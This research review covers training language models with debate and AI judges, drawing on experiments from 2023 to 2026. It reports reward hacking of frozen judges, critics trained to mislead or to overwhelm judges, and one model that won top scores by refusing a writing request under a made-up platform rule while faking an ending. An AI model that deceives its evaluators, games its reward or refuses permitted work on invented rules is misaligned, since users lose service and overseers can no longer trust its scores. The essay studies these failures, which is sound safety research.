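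Training may also exploit a judge's mistakes that selection could have found. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems against frozen judges, without a critic. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. Wang's interpretation is that training exploited wrong answers the judge would have accepted from the start. In four pairings of model and judge that Wang checked, most of the early rise in accuracy on the training problems came from models giving their most likely answer more consistently, not from learning to solve new problems. Selecting among existing answers could plausibly produce much the same gain.

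The case against best-of-N begins with how far it can move a model. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.4 for ten draws and only about 10 for 60,000 draws, the most Gao and colleagues tried. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, so the divergence grows much faster. Wang measured the divergence when the judge's false positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. It was between 5.0 and 7.3 for one pairing of model and judge, and between 13.5 and 15.8 for another. Reaching 5.0 with best-of-N would take about 400 draws, and reaching 15.8 about 20 million.

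These numbers overstate the difference in pressure, because reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement in score. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Even so, a critic that selects from ten attempts is probably under much less pressure than a trained one.

Best-of-N also differs from training in that it uses only the judge's ranking of the answers. A judge who scores every correct answer at 0.51 and every wrong one at 0.49 is perfect for best-of-N, but such small differences may give a model very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can train a worse policy than a less accurate reward model does.

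Best-of-N can't show a trick spreading from one question to others, so it probably underestimates judge hacking. In one of their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their maths problems. This opened a large gap between rewards on the training problems and on new ones for a model rewarded for correct answers, but a much smaller gap for a model rewarded for convincing the judge. Their intuitive explanation is that a judge may make the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

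Best-of-N selection and training have given different impressions of the critic's role. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, an unoptimized critic was about as useful as an optimized one. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against a frozen critic, this worked no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Their trained critics could also do harm, winning almost every debate with long critiques until the researchers imposed a word limit. The tasks and models differed, and the frozen-critic tests were preliminary, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, they are a good reason not to leave the critic untrained just because optimizing it made little difference under best-of-N.

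## What happens when debaters are trained against the judge?

In the first experiments on training language models to debate, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend and measured the judge's accuracy. In two experiments from 2026, the model gave its own answers, so researchers could also measure whether those answers improved.

### Early experiments with assigned sides

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one of the first attempts to train debaters against a judge. A version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of two answers to a QuALITY question about a story, without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred the side it argued for. The judge, another version of Claude 2 that couldn't read the story, was trained on the correct answers at the same time. On 500 new questions, judge accuracy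 rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions.

This improvement came from training the judge. Every version of the judge read arguments from the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, and stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy. The experiment is evidence that a judge can learn to judge debates more accurately, but not that debaters become more helpful as they learn to win.

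Arnesen, Rein and Michael found some evidence for that a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts and kept it fixed while they trained the debaters, which were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions.

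Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants to persuade the same judge. The judge sided with the consultants 36% of the time before this training and about half the time after it, but its accuracy showed no trend. The consultants seem to have learned what appeals to this one judge, because their win rates with it correlated only loosely (0.51) with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. For debaters, the correlation was 0.98. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones.

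The debaters' replies to each other contributed much less. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time in assigned consultancy, which uses one consultant, and 77% in debate. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%, and letting it read both together gave 75%. So the judge gained seven of the nine points between assigned consultancy and debate without any rebuttals. It was also as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

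The experimenters chose the answers in both experiments, so proposer accuracy had no meaning. A developer who wants a model that answers correctly would need to let the model choose its own answers.

### A judge that rejects correct answers

The researchers who sorted inference-only experiments into three kinds also trained debaters that choose their own answers. Their policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They compared four protocols:

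- In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a check against the known answer sets the reward. The researchers expected this to do best.
- In consultancy, the judge reads only the proposer's solution. They expected this to do worst.
- In the short debate, a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- In the long debate, the proposer also answers the critique, and the critic then replies once more.

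One model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts, and learned from both roles. The critic gained whatever the proposer lost. The judge stayed fixed during training and was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the original Qwen model.

Proposer accuracy on new problems rose under all four protocols. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the four accuracy curves were hard to tell apart. When training began, the Qwen judge could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

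Judge accuracy, by contrast, fell sharply after about the first 50 training steps in the long debate with the Llama judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually. The critic had learned to attack every solution forcefully, including correct ones. The researchers blame the game's rules, which always give the critic the last word and reward it only when the judge rejects a solution.

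A developer watching only judge accuracy would have thought training was failing. The proposer could still improve because training compared its reward in each debate with its average reward over eight debates on the same problem. A harsh judge can lower all eight rewards without changing which solutions score above the average.

Suppose a share $p$ of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts a correct solution with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Then a correct solution beats the group average by roughly

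$$a - \big[pa + (1-p)b\big] = (1-p)(a-b)$$

while judge accuracy is $pa + (1-p)(1-b)$. The table uses invented numbers, with 80% of solutions correct.

| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | MCC | Advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 90% | 20% | 88% | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| After the critic learns | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
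| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Once the critic has learned to attack everything, the judge is wrong more often than right. But it still accepts correct solutions at six times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favours correct solutions. The judge that accepts everything has much higher accuracy but gives the proposer no training signal. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a better measure than accuracy here because it is positive exactly when the judge accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones ($a > b$).

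The proposer's advantage from being right also shrinks as the critic gets better at winning, from 0.14 to 0.05 in the example. If the critic won every debate, the advantage would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

The evidence for debate in this experiment is thin. The researchers presented one run of each protocol, had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and hadn't yet tried a critic that doesn't learn. They describe the results as signs of life. The fall in judge accuracy seems better supported, because it occurred with both judges and its cause is visible in the transcripts.

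### Training against a frozen Gemini judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in August 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

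In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, it also read a short critique. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on every solution, and the proposer's reward was the share that accepted the solution. If six did, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. As in the experiment with MATH problems, one model learned both roles. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model with RLVR to see how much it could improve with perfectly accurate rewards.

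Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. It beat RLAIF by only 2.1 points, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.5. The true uncertainty is larger because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

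Comparing peaks also makes RLAIF look better than it is. Finding the peak requires an answer key, which a developer could use for rewards instead of a judge. Without one, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, and could easily go past the peak and lose much of the improvement. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider debate's lasting accuracy more important than its slightly higher peak.

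Debate training was slower and took more compute. Only half of each batch trained the proposer, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable.

During RLAIF, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights were frozen. The proposer's answers had changed, increasingly addressing the judge instead of the problem. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of answers used one such tactic. A test before training would have missed this change, because the judge was then still checking the mathematics at length.

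Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the players had stopped improving, by matching proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. A stable win rate alone wouldn't show that they had stopped, because both could be improving at the same rate. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, neither consistently beat its earlier opponents, and there was no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. This is some evidence that training had converged, which the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues requires. But matches between players from nearby stages of training can't show whether a very different strategy would win.

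### What the critic learned

One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution, because training on the reward had overridden the instruction. A static test with the honest prompt would therefore have shown how well the judge handles a fairly cooperative critic, but not how well it handles the hostile critic that training produced.

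Trained critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems and used emphatic language. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic dominated so much that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, although the critic still occasionally dominated at 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution it has read, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The researchers don't mind if the critic lies, because users will only ever see the proposer's first answer. They are more concerned that a word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge would then miss.

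Another of their tests shows how hard it is to persuade this judge of the truth. They used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. Critics rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict learned slowly. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This result suggests that the critic's knowledge may not be enough if the judge is too hard to sway or too inconsistent to benefit from it.

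Kenton and colleagues then told the players to mislead the judge. Proposers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with ordinary prompts. In one set of runs, they told both the proposer and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept making false claims throughout training, and the judge performed worse than in an ordinary debate. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same, so this is another case in which the judge got worse without much harm to the policy. Kenton and colleagues call prompting models to mislead a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

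A different change to the protocol did harm the policy. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions from the same policy and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, reading two sides together had made the judge more accurate. One likely reason is that the judge in that experiment always saw one correct answer and one wrong one, whereas two solutions from the same policy can both be wrong, and the judge must still reward one of them.

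### The judge's starting level and its rate of decline

To see whether a weaker judge needs more help from debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This judge probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in MCC, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Proposer accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

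Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training against the standard judge without a rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower, but both judges' MCC fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low starting level slows learning.

Suppose one judge starts with an MCC of 0.7 and loses 0.05 every 100 steps, while another starts at 0.5 and loses 0.01 every 100 steps. Both are at 0.45 after 500 steps. After 1,000 steps, the first has fallen to 0.2 and the second to 0.4. A test before training would favour the wrong judge for a long run because it doesn't measure how fast each judge will decline.

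The suggestion rests mainly on two curves from one experiment, and the curves differ in the number of turns as well as in the judge. The judge's starting MCC still matters, since a judge whose MCC stays at zero throughout training is useless.

The rate of decline presumably depends on how often the policy happens to produce something that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that mark single answers, without a critic. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which a policy learned to exploit the judge, it started with the kind that had the highest product. Exploitation also began sooner when that product was higher.

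A judge's static accuracy only partly indicates whether policies trained against it will learn to exploit it. When Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, policies learned to exploit the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and the judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. The more accurate judge made fewer mistakes on the policy's ordinary answers but was much more likely to accept certain worthless ones. The researchers had deliberately taught the starting policies to produce such answers, which otherwise appeared too rarely for training to reinforce them within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which mistakes a policy finds first than of how quickly an ordinary policy would find them.

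### Why the two 2026 experiments differ

Both experiments trained one model to act as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems against a frozen judge. In the experiment with MATH problems, the judge's performance deteriorated under debate while the proposer improved. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate kept the judge's performance stable and the proposer's accuracy from falling. Carro and colleagues, who cite both experiments, call debate a promising way to train models but consider how to stop models from exploiting the judge an open problem.

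| | Experiment with MATH problems | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Nearly solved by the original model | Room for improvement |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens (several hundred words) | 50 to 150 words |
| RLAIF or consultancy | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Judge under debate | Rejects more correct solutions | MCC stable for much longer |
| Runs of each protocol with a given judge | One | One to four |

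The word limit probably explains much of the difference in how well the judges did, because when the critic had no tight limit, Kenton and colleagues also saw it learn to overwhelm the judge. The two experiments may therefore differ mainly in whether the researchers restrained the critic.

It is harder to explain why the proposer improved in one experiment despite an overwhelming critic, while its accuracy collapsed in the other. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The original Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why the other researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions within that limit. A model might learn that from a weak signal, whereas learning new mathematics probably takes a more reliable one. The critic may also have won less consistently,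 so that the judge's verdicts still depended partly on whether the answer was correct.

The judge may accept wrong answers and reject correct ones in different proportions after training than before. In RLAIF, the Gemini judge increasingly accepted wrong answers, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more harmful mistake in training. In the debates about MATH problems, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

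The smaller experiment may have ended too early to show a decline without a critic, since its runs lasted about 100 steps. Kenton and colleagues also used a more capable model and updated all of its parameters. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, the comparison can't show which difference explains the results.

### A protocol that barely trained at all

The remaining experiment tested a form of debate with stronger theoretical guarantees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to deal with arguments whose flaw neither side can find. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains one. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but identifying which claim is false requires finding a factor,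 which may be too hard for either of them.

In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks its answer into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on the chosen claim until it reaches a claim a human can check. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover gains very little by challenging any of them.

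Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover trained to equilibrium will almost always answer correctly if it knows the answers to the smaller claims and the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. They add that a developer could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked. That would be an advantage over judge accuracy, which can only be measured with an answer key.

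Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, a paper presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used QuALITY questions, with Llama 3.2 1B as both prover and estimator. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final claims in place of the human. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on these checks in every iteration and the prover by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration.

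Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The KL divergence between the trained prover and the original model remained almost flat, so training had hardly changed the prover. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were mostly irrelevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

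Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. The measurements fit a simpler account, in which the prover learned almost nothing. They themselves write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. If so, accuracy measured before training would still have been roughly right afterwards, because the debaters had barely changed.

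Guan and Hou argue that the problem is a mismatch between game theory and how language models learn, not just scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the prover in the main run was updated only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times, and the models couldn't reliably break a claim into relevant parts to begin with. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. They don't think the results refute the protocol, and they recommend training the estimator on clean examples before letting the prover learn against it.

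## Does a judge that scores higher on fixed examples train a better model?

A developer who has settled on a protocol still has to choose a judge. Lyu and colleagues found one pair of judges for which it would have been a mistake to pick the one that scored higher on the same examples, though comparing scores this way is easy.

Researchers have made broader comparisons outside debate, mostly using language models or reward models as judges that score one answer at a time, much as a judge in consultancy does. The results may not apply to debate, where a critic could expose some of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit, or lead the judge into new ones.

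### Similar scores, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges, all versions of Qwen3, to predict the scores of a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The reference judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

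The fixed test measured how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 examples. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had the reference judge score the results.

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
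| 14B, non-reasoning, with marking guidelines | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges scored within 0.1 points of one another, but training with them gave three different results. Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement ended badly. Agreement predicted training results better among judges of the same kind. Versions of the 8B judge with short, medium and long reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the policies trained with them improved in the same order.

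The judges with long reasoning seem to have trained better models, but the evidence for this is the reference judge's own scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama model trained against the 4B judge and found that the model had learned to deceive the reference judge as well. For example, the reference judge gave 9 out of 9 to an answer that refused a request for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The answer claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then added text suggesting that it had ended, praised the refusal, and made up a rule against this exact request.

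The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers read. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

This model is much worse for a user than the one training started from, so the experiment is poor evidence that reasoning judges train better models. A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the reference judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so whatever fools one also fools the other. The two judges can therefore agree because they make the same mistakes. Most debate experiments avoid this problem by checking answers against an answer key.

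### Where accuracy predicts the outcome

Studies of reward models cover many more judges and define accuracy as the share of cases in which the model scores the better answer highest. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an early benchmark, tended to go with worse results after training.

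The strongest evidence for accuracy comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. They scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark, most of which involves picking the one correct answer out of four. They then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked.

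Accuracy was much less informative when Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when a reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy or learned from different prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. The researchers conclude that a good score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

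Some benchmarks predict selection less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results. The two older benchmarks in its comparison had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14.

Accuracy predicts selection better than training partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. If half the answers are right, the judge in the earlier example, who scores right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49, has a reward variance of 0.0001. A judge who scores them 0.8 and 0.3 has a variance of 0.0625, which is 625 times as large.

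The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

In this example, that makes the minimum about 8.5 times as long for the first judge. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of answers. Rescaling would remove the difference in an example this simple, but with a real judge it would also magnify random errors.

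To test the theory, the researchers took a perfectly accurate reward and moved its scores closer together, which lowered their variance. A small language model improved more slowly with this reward than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its own answers correctly. Improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with the average of the two. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers included the altered reward. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could even reverse.

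The source of the answers used to measure accuracy also mattered. One reward model correctly ranked 76% of answer pairs from a standard dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself. Reward models with a gap like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

In debate, a critic that wins nearly every time would also lower reward variance.

### Which mistakes a policy can exploit

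Two judges can be right equally often for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The same policy improved when trained against one judge and collapsed when trained against the other.

These judges explain their verdicts, so the researchers could check the explanations. In one example, somebody is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has a bulleted list. Training against this judge would teach a policy to write lists. The judge whose policy collapsed gave a wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other judge.

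Lai and colleagues then compared all the judges they had used for training. Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the policies' results (0.22 to 0.38). A stricter measure, which counts a verdict as correct only if the reason is right too, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

The contrast between ordinary accuracy and the stricter measure depends heavily on the one collapse. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Six judges are very few, but the pattern is plausible. Ordinary accuracy tracked modest differences between policies fairly well but did not predict the collapse.

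*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why some scoring mistakes do much more damage than others. In its simplified model of training, an answer generally becomes more common if its score is above the policy's current average. Scoring a wrong answer too highly is therefore usually harmless if the score is still below that average, but if the score is above it, the mistake can slow training or lead to reward hacking.

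Mistakes about answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, but only for a limited time. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so it doesn't rule out the earlier example in which a rare style took over.

Some scoring mistakes even help training, because accurate scores can leave a policy stuck on mediocre answers if it gives those often and excellent ones rarely. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which was much easier for it at the start. With half credit for each instruction, the model could end up learning only the easy one. Giving no credit for partial success could get it to learn both.

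The researchers used this theory to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes likely to be harmless. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, on answers collected in advance. In training, a mistake matters more if the policy often gives that answer and the judge scores it well above the average, and both the frequency and the margin change as the policy learns. This would explain why accuracy is good at predicting best-of-N results, where the policy never changes, and at separating poor judges from adequate ones. It is least reliable for choosing between good judges of different kinds before a long training run.

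### Mistakes that judges share

If one judge has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to use several and take a vote. This works best when the judges make different mistakes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones.

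More accurate judges can share more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

But greater independence doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

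Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar problems in a panel of nine models from seven families. On one language-understanding task, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this task and beat the panel on two others, but a developer would need an answer key to identify that judge.

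These figures come from fixed examples, and training can make the problem worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found this with a hidden-anchor audit. The anchor is a check against the known answer that the judge never sees and training never uses, so any rise in the judge's approval without a matching rise in correct answers must come from the judge's mistakes.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a short fixed format without reasoning at length first. After two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 new problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 21% to 20%. In a comparison run that used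 the answer key as the reward, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

This judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training, so a fixed test would have clearly shown that it was poor. A comparison between model sizes is more relevant to choosing a judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the 8B model began as the strictest judge of its own wrong answers, accepting 44% of them, compared with 65% for the 4B model and 60% for the 14B model. After training, the 8B model accepted 93% and the other two accepted 89%. The 8B model had lost its early advantage, though the final difference could be due to chance.

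Zhou then showed the 4B model's answers to judges that had not been used to train it. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

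If the panel's members had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The panel was still stricter than any of its members, but the policy had trained against only one of them, and the other two also became more lenient.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training made the wrong answers more plausible, so every judge's acceptance rate rose at once, and no voting rule that counts approval in an answer's favour can correct for that. When the panel itself was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

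The problem depends on how often the policy is wrong, because the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can grow only as large as the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason at length and already got 84% of problems right, the gap after training was only about 9 points. Chance also matters, as a Gemma policy learned to exploit its judge in three of five runs and showed no sign of it in the other two.

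If the critic and the judge in a debate find the same wrong answers plausible, the critic will have little to say against them, so shared mistakes could weaken a debate as they weaken a panel. None of the experiments above tested this directly.

### Having the judge answer first

Zhou greatly reduced how often a judge accepted the trained policy's wrong answers by changing the judge's instructions. The judge accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if unsure. The same judge accepted 1.2% when told to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge could see the policy's answer both times.

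If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only answers that match, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The 72% figure suggests that the judge told to recompute was mostly following the answer it was shown.

Zhou also used a judge of this kind as the training reward, having it solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. This nearly perfect judge prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

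The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs and measured the gap between how often they approved their choice and how often it worked. Having the judge write its own answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

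Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so this remedy won't carry over directly. Zhou describes the evidence as close to consultancy and treats debate as a separate mechanism. But a judge might be able to work out a single disputed step before reading either side's argument about it. The gpt-oss judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment would be a natural one to test, because it did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's response to read.

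## Which dishonest arguments can a fixed set of transcripts fail to contain?

A set of a few hundred transcripts can miss a rare dishonest argument by chance, and a large enough set would include it. Other dishonest arguments would be missing however many transcripts researchers collected, because the debaters can't or won't make them, or because the questions give no opportunity to use them.

### Why more transcripts may not help

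A fixed set of transcripts may lack dishonest arguments that its debaters weren't skilled enough to make. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can only test models that exist, so they looked for a trend that might continue. In debate, agents that were better at winning over the judge also gained more by telling the truth, while in consultancy there was no clear trend. This is encouraging for debate, but the trend comes from only five agents and can't reveal a tactic that none of them could carry out. Stored transcripts also don't reflect newer models, so those that Khan and colleagues collected in 2024 test a judge against debaters like GPT-4-Turbo, however capable later debaters become.

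Debaters told to lie may also lie badly, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their own experiment and of earlier ones. In a 2025 experiment on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If the same is true of factual questions, part of the truthful debaters' advantage in Khan and colleagues' tournament may come from the models' honesty training rather than from lies being harder to defend. A model that had learned to deceive wouldn't have this handicap.

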